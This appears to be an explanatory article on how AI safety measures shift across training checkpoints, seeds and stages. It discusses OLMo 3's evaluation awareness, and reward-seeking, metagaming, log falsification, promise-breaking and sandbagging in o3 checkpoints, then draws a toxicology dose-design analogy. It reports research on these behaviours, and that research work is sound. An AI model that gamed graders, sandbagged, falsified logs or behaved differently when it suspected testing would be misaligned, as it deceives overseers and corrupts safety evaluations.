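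With Gu and colleagues' own training method, the attack success rate fell while utility rose. A version of GRPO that gives one reward to a whole episode gained utility but let more harmful actions through. A third method, GiGPO, swung back and forth between the two. Gu and colleagues combined the measures into one score, J, which is the share of unsafe episodes flagged plus the share of safe ones left alone, minus 1. After step 150, the standard deviation of J between tests was less than half as large with their method as with GRPO, and less than a third as large as with GiGPO. Checkpoint noise depends on the training method, so an evaluator can't simply reuse an estimate from someone else's run.

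The test is still imprecise at any one checkpoint. If half of the 750 episodes are unsafe and the monitor misses 28% of the unsafe ones, roughly the finished model's miss rate on its test sets, the attack success rate has a standard error of 2.3 points. But a lasting change shows up in several neighbouring tests, and the average of five has a standard error of only about 1 point if their noise is independent.

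Gu and colleagues draw their curves as five-test moving averages, which shrink a dip that appears in only one test to a fifth of its depth. They also plot the individual tests, so such dips stay visible.

They also report the average size of the change in J from one test to the next, which is useful alongside the standard deviation. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, the average change should be about 1.13 times the standard deviation. A much lower ratio means that the score is drifting, so neighbouring scores are similar and a run of several low ones is less surprising.

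### When the timing depends on the seed

The remaining source of noise is the seed. Seed noise was about twice as large as prompt-sampling error in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, but not in *StepSafe*, where the finished monitor's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three seeds and the sampling error from its 4,033 test episodes is about 0.7 points. But three seeds are too few to estimate the true spread precisely. If the values are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

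Seeds don't affect whether one particular run had a reversal, since both checkpoints come from that run. But they can change when it happens.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, show how much the timing can vary. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They describe a late decline rather than a rise followed by a fall, and the training isn't safety training. Still, theirs is one of the few studies to track a broad change in language-model behaviour checkpoint by checkpoint with more than one seed.

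One study trained 12 open models for about 40 steps, with two seeds each. At each checkpoint, it collected three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Each model was compared with a copy trained on secure code. Taking the difference between their scores removes changes that any training on code would cause, but the difference is noisier than a single score.

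Only two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Another three did so with one seed and not the other. For the two consistent models, these were the last checkpoints with no significant misalignment:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 | Step 12 |

For Qwen3-235B, the onset moved by 12 steps, more than a quarter of the run. The text describes a checkpoint every five steps, but the reported steps are multiples of four, so each onset is known only to within four or five steps. A finding of "no significant misalignment" also depends on the size of the test. A larger test could detect the same decline earlier, so the reported steps mark when the change became detectable, which may be later than when it began. The timing is useful in practice because the last safe checkpoints had already learned 93% of the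 coding task on average.

Researchers often average several seeds to reduce noise, but averaging runs like these hides how sudden the change is. Suppose alignment drops by 3 points within four steps in every run, at a moment that varies evenly between step 12 and step 28. The average then slopes down gently over about 20 steps, although no single run did anything of the kind. If every run drops by the same amount D,

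average drop by step t = D × (share of runs that have already dropped)

Averaging across runs shrinks a temporary dip more, because runs that have recovered offset those that are still low. If each run dips by D points for w steps, and the timing varies evenly over a longer period of S steps, the average dip is about D × w/S points deep. For example, a 40-point collapse that lasts 20 steps, with timing that varies over 200 steps, appears in the average as a 4-point dip.

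If each run drops sharply by D but at a different time, the standard deviation between seeds reaches D/2 when half of the runs have dropped, far larger than before or after. A published average whose error bands suddenly widen in the middle may therefore hide a sharp change, and the individual curves will show whether it does. Researchers can also record the time and depth of each run's drop and average those. Lining up the runs at their lowest points before averaging would produce a convincing dip even if nothing happened, because noise alone gives every run a lowest point.

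### Separate models for each point on the curve

Some curves in this literature compare separately trained models rather than checkpoints from a single run. Latif and colleagues trained GRPO models on 30, 50, 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 different prompts, and the unsafe rates were 21.3%, 23.7%, 19.5%, 17.4%, 16.6% and 15.2%, respectively. They describe the pattern as non-monotonic because of the rise at 50 prompts. But they trained only one model per prompt count, so differences between runs affect every comparison. Even if sampling were the only source of error, it would take about 2,300 independent responses per model to make the 2.4-point rise statistically significant, and no number of responses could rule out the seed as the cause.

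*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) applies the same design to timing. Its researchers trained several models, each with safety data introduced at a different point in pretraining. The best time depended on the decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text. The location of a peak therefore depends on both training and decoding, and an evaluator who uses another decoding method may find the peak somewhere else.

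The amount of toxic training data can also have an optimum. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that a moderate share of toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to detoxify later, apparently because the model learns a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which developers can then suppress. A developer who compared only models trained with no toxic text and with a great deal of it could easily miss this benefit.

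## OLMo 3: a measure that rises, falls and rises across training stages

A language model usually goes through several different stages of training, and a measure can change direction when a new stage begins. Outsiders can rarely check for this because most developers release only the finished model. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the training data and checkpoints from every stage.

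The Think version of OLMo 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. After pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, it goes through three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing well. Many of these tasks, such as maths and coding problems, have answers that a program can check. The stages are mostly meant to improve reasoning and general usefulness, but the SFT and DPO data also include thousands of safety prompts.

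### Awareness from stage to stage

A reasoning model that receives a harmful request sometimes writes in its reasoning that the user may be testing it. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) followed it through the training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Each checkpoint received the same 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks and generated eight responses to each prompt. A judge model flagged every response whose reasoning raised the possibility of a test.

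| Stage | Checkpoints tested | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 | Negligible, about 1.2% at the last checkpoint |
| SFT | Several | High, with a mild decline during the stage |
| DPO | 1 | Much lower |
| Reinforcement learning | 10, from step 50 to step 2,300 | Rises about 1.5-fold on average |

An evaluator who tested only the pretrained and finished models would see awareness rise from almost nothing and would have no reason to suspect that one stage had lowered it. If they compared the last SFT checkpoint with the finished model instead, they would see only the net result of a fall and a rise, which could be close to zero even if both were large.

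The evidence for the fall comes mostly from one checkpoint, because the developers released only one from the DPO stage. The only other evidence comes from the early reinforcement-learning checkpoints, since that training started from the DPO weights. Awareness could have dropped within the first few DPO steps, declined gradually, or gone lower still and partly recovered. The DPO checkpoint may also be unrepresentative, because Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, and a model from another run might have had a different level of awareness. The later rise is better supported, since awareness also increased between the first and last reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

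The test itself was fairly large. Four of the benchmarks contributed 100 prompts each, or 800 responses per checkpoint. But eight responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and Bharadwaj and Kirk put the effective sample at about 200 per point. The usual formula is

effective sample = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, K the number of responses to each, and ρ the correlation between responses to the same prompt. An effective sample of 200 implies a ρ of about 0.43. If awareness is near 20%, each point then has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A sharp fall can easily exceed that, but many of the smaller movements on a single benchmark can't.

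Because the training data are public, other researchers can fill gaps between the released checkpoints. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* contains checkpoints from every 25 steps of a re-run of the first 100 SFT steps, which used the original data in the original order. The checkpoints are meant for tracing awareness in early fine-tuning. A similar re-run of DPO could show when the fall happened.

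### An unexplained fall

To find out why the stages differ, Bharadwaj and Kirk looked at 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. The SFT responses mention a possible test 21% of the time, which probably explains why awareness is high after that stage. In the DPO data, 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones mention a possible test. They suggest that DPO lowers awareness because most of the preferred responses don't mention one.

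This explanation is incomplete, because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, it minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the current model gives a response, π₀ is the probability before DPO, β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the only thing that matters about a response is whether it mentions a test. Pairs in which both responses do so, or neither does, then cancel out. If the two responses in a pair are independent, only the chosen one mentions a test in 0.08 × 0.984, or 7.9%, of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.92 × 0.016, or 1.5%. Pairs that favour awareness outnumber pairs that disfavour it by about five to one, so DPO should increase awareness. This calculation doesn't use the 21% rate in the SFT data.

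Real responses differ in many other ways, and DPO may favour a style of reasoning that includes fewer remarks about tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk may also have analysed the wrong data, since they used the sets made for the 7B model and the 32B model has its own. The fall has no good explanation yet, which is another reason to use more than one checkpoint.

### What other teams found

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested the 32B model at the end of each stage on two other sets of harmful requests. Evaluation awareness was similar after SFT and DPO, then much higher after reinforcement learning.

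Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each. These are the shares of responses with any sign of awareness:

| Model | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The 32B model shows no fall at DPO. Its later rise of 2.3 points is four standard errors if all 3,000 responses are independent, and 2.3 standard errors if the three responses to each prompt always agree. The 7B model shows a fall and a partial recovery, but the evidence for this dip is weaker. The fall is 2.7 standard errors under the first assumption and 1.6 under the second, and the recovery isn't significant under either.

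All three teams found the rise during reinforcement learning in the 32B model, but only Bharadwaj and Kirk found the fall before it. The difference may come from the prompts or from how each team measured awareness. Feng and colleagues excluded responses that expressed only a suspicion that the scenario was fictional. Heidari and colleagues stopped each response after 1,024 tokens, so they would have missed remarks that came later in the reasoning. All three teams tested checkpoints from the same model's training run. Their results confirm that those checkpoints differ, but another run might not show the same rise.

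Other measures also change at the DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user's view) more than doubles after DPO and stays high through reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues found that DPO made unsafe answers more common in both the Think version and the Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then made unsafe answers less common on one of two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench.

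Comparing the Instruct model only after the first and last stages of post-training would show a clear rise in unsafe responses on just one of the two benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, its unsafe rate was 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% after reinforcement learning, a difference of about four of the 440 prompts and less than one standard error. On AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. With 1,200 prompts, that is nearly five standard errors, so the final model was less safe on those prompts than the SFT model.

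### Five benchmarks that move together

Bharadwaj and Kirk found that awareness rose unevenly during reinforcement learning, with small ups and downs that roughly coincided across the five benchmarks. They suggest that the model has a general tendency to mention tests, and that each benchmark triggers it to a different degree.

All five benchmarks test the same weights, so checkpoint noise can move their scores together, and their agreement on each dip does not amount to five independent replications. If awareness were flat, noise alone would give one benchmark a local dip at a given middle checkpoint one time in three. The chance that all five dip together would be 1 in 243 (3⁵) if their noise were independent, but still one in three if all of it were shared.

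Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each score has response noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, independent across benchmarks, and shared checkpoint noise of 2 points. The average of the five then has a standard deviation of

√(2² + 2.8²/5) ≈ 2.4 points

Without the shared part, the total would be 1.3 points. Adding more benchmarks would shrink only the second term, so the total would always be at least 2 points.

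The benchmarks use different prompts, so their agreement makes response noise an unlikely explanation. The weights probably changed in a way that affected awareness generally, unless the test setup varied between checkpoints. Retesting the same checkpoints would help rule that out. Only a training run with another seed could show whether the training method is responsible.

A second run of a 32B model is expensive, but the fluctuations within one run give some idea of how much a second run's results would differ. Heineman and colleagues found that, in small models, benchmarks with noisier scores over the final checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. The correlation was strong both for runs that differed in their initial weights (R² = 0.82) and for runs that differed in data order (R² = 0.86).

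### How awareness distorts measured safety

Bharadwaj and Kirk started from a finding by researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, published as *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026). About 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a possible test, and those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. If the model refuses more because it suspects a test, its score overstates how often it would refuse real users. In simplified form,

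measured refusal rate = R₀ + v × g

where R₀ is the refusal rate when the model doesn't mention a test, v is the share of responses that do, and g is the extra refusal in those responses. With the figures above, the inflation is only 0.1 to 1.1 points. It could be much larger where awareness is common, and in Feng and colleagues' main experiments, between 13% and 52% of responses mentioned a test.

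Changes in awareness can create an apparent reversal in robustness. Suppose that at every checkpoint a model refuses 70% of harmful requests when it doesn't mention a test and 88% when it does. If awareness goes from 30% to 10% to 50% over three checkpoints, the measured refusal rate goes from 75.4% to 71.8% to 79.0%. The evaluator would see robustness fall and then rise above its starting level, although the model's refusal rate in each situation never changed.

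Refusal rates also vary with the kind of test the model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often led it to mention a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user might be testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user might be testing its safety. Measured refusal could therefore rise while total awareness stayed the same, if the model suspected safety tests more often and ability tests less often.

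These gaps don't show how much of the refusal is due to awareness, because a blatantly harmful prompt may provoke both refusal and awareness. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses that mentioned a test with responses to the same prompt that didn't. The extra refusal seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot between checkpoints and showed no clear pattern during SFT.

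Feng and colleagues' experiments on another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, suggest that discarding every response that mentions a test wouldn't be enough to correct the score. They identified neurons whose activity changes when the model writes about being tested, and held them at their average level for other text. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less. On questions where it mentioned no test with or without the intervention, refusal still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when they held random neurons fixed. They estimate that the missing mentions of tests account for only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusal. About half comes from a direct effect of the same neurons on refusal, and some of the remainder may come from awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down.

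DPO may have made OLMo 3 less likely to write about tests without making it any worse at recognising them. Heidari and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish benchmark prompts from ordinary user requests. The classifier worked better after SFT than before, and about as well after the later stages as after SFT. Its score on a given prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test.

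## OpenAI's o3: what four checkpoints can support

OpenAI and Apollo Research have studied some intermediate checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that made OpenAI's reasoning model o3 more capable, before any safety training. The checkpoints show how a tendency to misbehave can grow during this stage. Comparing the last checkpoint with the released o3 gives a rough idea of what changed afterwards.

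During this kind of training, an automated grader sets the rewards, and developers hope the model learns to do what they intended. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

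### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to Python code that builds lists in a single line, while users preferred an explicit loop. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both styles work equally well. If the first copy writes more single-line lists than the second, the model is following the grader over the users.

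The documents need to describe two parties that want conflicting things, because models generalise from what one party wants to what another wants. In early trials, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. Its documents described a fictional EU law that required single-line lists, and the model concluded that the leadership must want them too.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

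gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is how often one copy uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style, and R₂ is how often the other copy uses it. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move.

The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions make 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 across the four checkpoints. Each model took 14 evaluations, four of which were the researchers' original coding tests. In the other ten, the code was part of a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the code's style counted towards the gap.

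Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models with known loyalties. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. They also tested a Redwood Research model whose training had taught it to cheat on coding tasks. On simple Python problems, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

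### A clear average and mixed details

Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap trended upward across the four o3 checkpoints for every pair that included the grader. It changed much less for the other pairs. Højmark and colleagues then calculated the probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint ("late") than at the first ("early"):

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
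|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The rise was nearly monotonic on the first two evaluations. On Ethical-Dilemma Coding, the gap between grader and users probably shrank, since the probability of a rise was only 0.171. The ten added evaluations give 30 more such probabilities, 20 of which exceed 0.95. So the average rose, but reward-seeking did not clearly rise in every setting.

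These probabilities also don't measure the size of a change. One control pair, users versus EU law, reached 0.980 on the average of all 14, although its gap changed much less than the grader's.

The largest effect came from a separate experiment on honesty, which used only the early and late checkpoints. In Broken Promises Coding, the model can finish its task only with a certain tool, and it gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

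| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 attempts per rate, the 62-point increase in the gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so response noise can't explain it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model can falsify reports to a regulator.

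The gap is more informative than the individual rates because, at the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise far less often than the model did before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading thousands of documents about honesty made both copies more honest, whichever party was supposed to value it.

### Which noise the intervals include

The paper's credible intervals and the probabilities in the table above account for the limited number of responses, but not for three other kinds of noise.

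One is the fine-tuning itself. Højmark and colleagues trained one model per setting and ran it on all 14 evaluations, so an accident in one fine-tune could shift many of the scores together. For a given pair of parties, the average gap depends on six fine-tuned models (three style features, two directions). If chance in fine-tuning moves each model's log-odds with a standard deviation of s, the average gap has a standard deviation of

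√6 × s / 3 ≈ 0.8s

and neither more responses nor more evaluations will shrink it.

Five repeats of one fine-tune on a smaller model give an estimate of this noise. Their final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. With 200 to 245 usable responses per run, response noise alone would typically spread five rates over almost 6 points, so there was no sign of extra variation. This is only mild reassurance, because the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents and used an older training recipe. The o3 results are better evidence, because the three pairs that include the grader used separate fine-tuned models and the average gap rose for all three.

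The intervals also leave out checkpoint noise, so the late checkpoint may be at a high point by chance. Testing two or three neighbouring checkpoints would show how much the gap normally varies.

Finally, there was only one training run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, so even a probability of 1.000 applies only to these two sets of weights. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a related tendency in the same o3 run. They call it metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming increased during that run, and they report that it also increased in more recent runs, which provides some support from outside the o3 run.

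### Between the early and late checkpoints

The honesty experiment can't reveal a reversal, because two scores always look monotonic. The gap may have grown steadily from 16 to 78 points, or it may have risen above 90 and started shrinking before the late checkpoint.

Testing honesty at the two middle checkpoints would fill in this curve and take only four more fine-tuned models, on top of the 144 already trained for coding style.

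The coding-style results are better in this respect because the four checkpoints are evenly spaced. A reversal that the tests missed must have started and ended within a third of the period studied, unless it was small enough to look like noise. But the published probabilities compare only the first and last checkpoints, so they can't show whether the small departures from a steady rise were real. That requires a test that uses all four. As with the butadiene data, four scores in ascending order are only modest evidence of a rise by themselves, so most of the evidence comes from the size of the increase.

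Other measures appear not to have moved steadily during this run. The planted preferences appeared in the late checkpoint's reasoning more often than in the early one's, but the increase was not strictly monotonic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a clearer case, a test in which the model privately fills in a survey about upgrades it would like, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training and ended close to where it began. Some of that movement may be noise, but an evaluator with only the two endpoints would have missed all of it.

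### A second method with no consistent rise

Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, stating the grader's preference and the rival preference in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on documents. With this information in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69 percentage points between the early and late checkpoints, while the gap between grader and leadership went from 50 to 48. When they put it in either of the two channels developers use for instructions, both gaps were smaller at the late checkpoint.

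They think metagaming distorts this method. When a prompt describes an explicit conflict between a model's grader and its users, the model may treat the prompt as a test and respond with what the tester seems to want. The late checkpoint metagames more, so the distortion would grow during training and could hide a real rise. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps for an unrelated reason.

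Both explanations are plausible, but part of the case against the prompt method is circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase with training, and they count the method's failure to show an increase as evidence against it. Both methods correctly identified most of the loyalties the researchers planted. The stronger argument for the document method is that it also detected the change in Redwood's model, which Højmark and colleagues had not trained.

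Whether a curve rises or falls can therefore depend on the method, as it did with weak and strong attacks on image classifiers. Researchers who choose the method before seeing the results cannot pick it because it produced the shape they expected.

### Before and after safety training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the deployed version of o3, which had gone through safety training. Results in two of their test environments changed in opposite directions. In Log Falsification, the model records readings that exceed a required limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. It is strongly instructed to pursue a goal that makes this tempting. In Sandbagging QA, the model answers questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as developers removing its abilities and not deploying it. The misaligned action is to give wrong answers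 on purpose.

| Environment | Measure | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Log Falsification | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Sandbagging QA | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The rise in sandbagging is unlikely to be random variation between responses unless the samples were very small, since about 100 independent responses per model would make it statistically significant. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such increases rare, so this environment isn't typical of their tests.

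An average would hide the increase in sandbagging. Across these two environments, the average rate of misaligned actions falls from about 48% to about 6%, even though sandbagging became six times as common. In an average over five environments, the 9.1-point rise in sandbagging would add only 1.8 points, while the fall in log falsification would subtract 18.9. Log-odds reduce the imbalance, but the fall is still about four times as large as the rise, compared with about ten times in percentage points.

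The average also depends on which environments it includes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya focus on five environments that they first chose for technical reasons, and they say there is no principled reason to combine those five in particular. An evaluator looking for reversals should therefore examine each environment's curve before averaging.

Two points also can't show when either change happened, just as a single DPO checkpoint couldn't show when OLMo 3's awareness fell. Sandbagging in o3 might have risen well above 10.8% and then fallen partway back, and these figures wouldn't reveal that reversal.

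The cause is just as uncertain. The changes could come from anything OpenAI did to the model between the late checkpoint and deployment, and safety training is only the most obvious candidate. Testing checkpoints from immediately before and after safety training would narrow down the cause. It would be stronger evidence to train a second model from the same starting checkpoint without the safety data and see whether the changes still occur.

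Even if safety training was responsible, it isn't clear what the model learned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that deployed o3 sandbags at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities, but a model that misread the prompt as a request to do badly would get the same score. For log falsification, they suggest that the model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or that it may still reason about the grader without writing this down. As with OLMo 3, a model that suspects it is being tested may also look safer than it is.

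Højmark and colleagues' method could help decide between these explanations because it doesn't rely on what the model writes in its reasoning. They found that whether the late checkpoint falsified reports depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. If deployed o3 started falsifying logs again after learning from planted documents that the grader rewards falsification, safety training would have mainly changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

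## How toxicologists space doses and set thresholds

The studies of OLMo 3 and o3 used whatever checkpoints the developers had kept. Toxicologists have to choose their doses before a study begins, and they have published detailed advice on how to choose them. They have also argued for decades about how to turn results from three or four doses into a single threshold, a dose low enough to base a safety limit on. Evaluators have a similar problem when they decide whether a model has lost robustness.

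### Three doses and a control

Regulators in many countries accept animal studies that follow the test guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A typical guideline, *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025), calls for a control group and at least three dose groups, each with at least ten male and ten female animals, preferably rats. Every animal in a dose group gets the same dose each day for at least 90 days, and pathologists then examine its organs. The top dose should cause toxicity but not death or severe suffering, and the lowest should cause no observable harm.

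The doses in between often follow a fixed ratio. *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* (Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes designs that add a fixed amount at each step from designs that multiply by a fixed factor. With a top dose of 90 mg per kg of body weight, adding equal amounts gives 30, 60 and 90, while multiplying by three gives 10, 30 and 90. Multiplying covers a wider range with the same number of animals and puts more of the doses at the low end, where the threshold usually lies.

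OECD recommends spacing doses by factors of two to four, and often prefers adding a fourth dose group to leaving a gap of more than about six- to ten-fold. Its separate guidance on cancer and other long-term effects (OECD, 2011) gives some of the reasons. If the top dose turns out to have been too high, the next dose down has to supply the evidence, which is difficult if it is far lower. The lowest dose needs to be high enough for the study to have a reasonable chance of detecting an effect there, but low enough to be informative about the amounts that people actually encounter.

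The spacing between doses doesn't have to be regular. OECD suggests putting doses closer together where the threshold probably lies, or on either side of a dose where the biology is likely to change, such as the dose at which enzymes become saturated. Laboratories look for these regions in shorter preliminary studies. If a small increase in dose makes an injury much worse in a short study, the doses in the long study should be considerably lower.

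Three doses at fourfold intervals span only a 16-fold range. A study that uses them can miss an effect that occurs only between two doses or only below the lowest one. The second possibility matters in the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics.

### How high the top dose should be

Toxicologists have long disagreed about how high the top dose should be. One side wants it to cause clear signs of toxicity, because small groups of animals often miss rare effects. If a substance causes a tumour in one animal in 100, a group of 50 has about a 60% chance of showing no tumours. A higher dose should make the tumour more common and easier to detect. This reasoning led to the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that causes toxic effects without causing death or slowing weight gain by more than 10%. On this view, a study that finds no tumours is reassuring only if its top dose was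 high enough.

Other toxicologists object that a body under that much stress may react in ways it never would at ordinary doses. The enzymes that break the substance down may become saturated, so the amount in the blood rises faster than the dose. Tissue may regenerate to replace dying cells, which can itself lead to tumours. A tumour that appears only under these conditions may be irrelevant to people. These toxicologists prefer doses at which the body still handles the chemical normally. For medicines, where researchers know how much patients will take, they can set the top dose as a multiple of human exposure.

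The OECD describes broad agreement that the top dose in a study meant to identify cancer hazards should ideally cause slight toxicity without killing tissue or saturating the metabolism. But some regulators want more severe toxicity than others, so one may accept a study that another rejects. A lower top dose makes the results more relevant to people but makes the study less likely to detect an effect.

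An excessive top dose can also produce a false reversal. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes a cancer study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin. All the female rats on the top dose had died by week 69, and they had fewer tumours than those on lower doses, presumably because they had been exposed for less time. The number of tumours therefore rose and then fell with dose, although the top dose was the most dangerous. The guidance allows analysts to leave out such a group if they have a biological reason and document it.

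Overtrained models can mislead evaluators in the same way. If late training damages a chatbot so badly that it can't write a convincing phishing email, its attack success rate will fall, and an evaluator may conclude that it has become more robust. Testing every checkpoint on harmless writing tasks as well would reveal the damage.

### The no-effect level

The traditional threshold is the no-effect level, the highest tested dose with no statistically significant adverse effect. Regulators divide it by an uncertainty factor, commonly 100, to obtain an acceptable daily intake for people. Suppose a laboratory counts the rats that develop liver lesions at each dose:

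| Daily dose (mg/kg) | Rats with lesions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 |
| 10 | 1 of 20 |
| 30 | 4 of 20 |
| 90 | 12 of 20 |

The result at 90 mg/kg is far beyond chance. At 30 mg/kg, four rats, a fifth of the group, had lesions, compared with none of the controls. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.11 in Fisher's exact test), so 30 mg/kg is the no-effect level, even though the 95% confidence interval for the true lesion rate at that dose extends up to 44%.

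The name "no-effect level" is misleading, because it means only that one particular study failed to detect an effect at that dose. More and colleagues report that the estimated effect at this level, averaged over a number of studies, is close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes such as lesions and close to 5% for measurements such as organ weight.

The no-effect level must also be one of the tested doses, so it depends on which doses the laboratory chose. If every tested dose has a significant effect, assessors may have to start from the lowest one, even though a smaller dose might also be harmful.

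A more serious fault is that small or noisy studies tend to give higher no-effect levels, so a company that tests more rats is likely to get a stricter limit on its product. If the laboratory doubled its groups and found the same percentages, 8 of 40 rats would have lesions at 30 mg/kg, against none in the control group. That difference would be significant (p = 0.005), and the no-effect level would drop to 10 mg/kg.

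Expert judgement can correct some of this. A careful toxicologist wouldn't ignore lesions in four rats out of 20. But as More and colleagues point out, different assessors may then reach different decisions from the same data.

### The benchmark dose

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose. The analyst fits a curve to all the groups at once and finds the dose at which the curve reaches a chosen small change in response. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is an extra risk of 10%:

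extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Here P(d) is the probability of the effect at dose d. Extra risk is the share of otherwise unaffected animals that develop the effect because of the dose. The regulator normally uses the lower confidence bound of the benchmark dose as the threshold, so more uncertainty leads to a stricter limit.

A simple curve for the rats is P(d) = 1 − e^(−bd), which starts at zero because no control animal had lesions. The best fit is b = 0.00885, and the curve reaches 10% at

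d = −ln(0.9) / b = 0.105 / 0.00885 ≈ 12 mg/kg

Steeper curves are also compatible with the data. The one-sided 95% limit is about b = 0.0130, which gives a lower bound of 8 mg/kg for the benchmark dose. The two methods respond to a larger study in opposite ways:

| Threshold (mg/kg) | 20 rats per group | 40 rats per group, same percentages |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect level | 30 | 10 |
| Benchmark dose | 12 | 12 |
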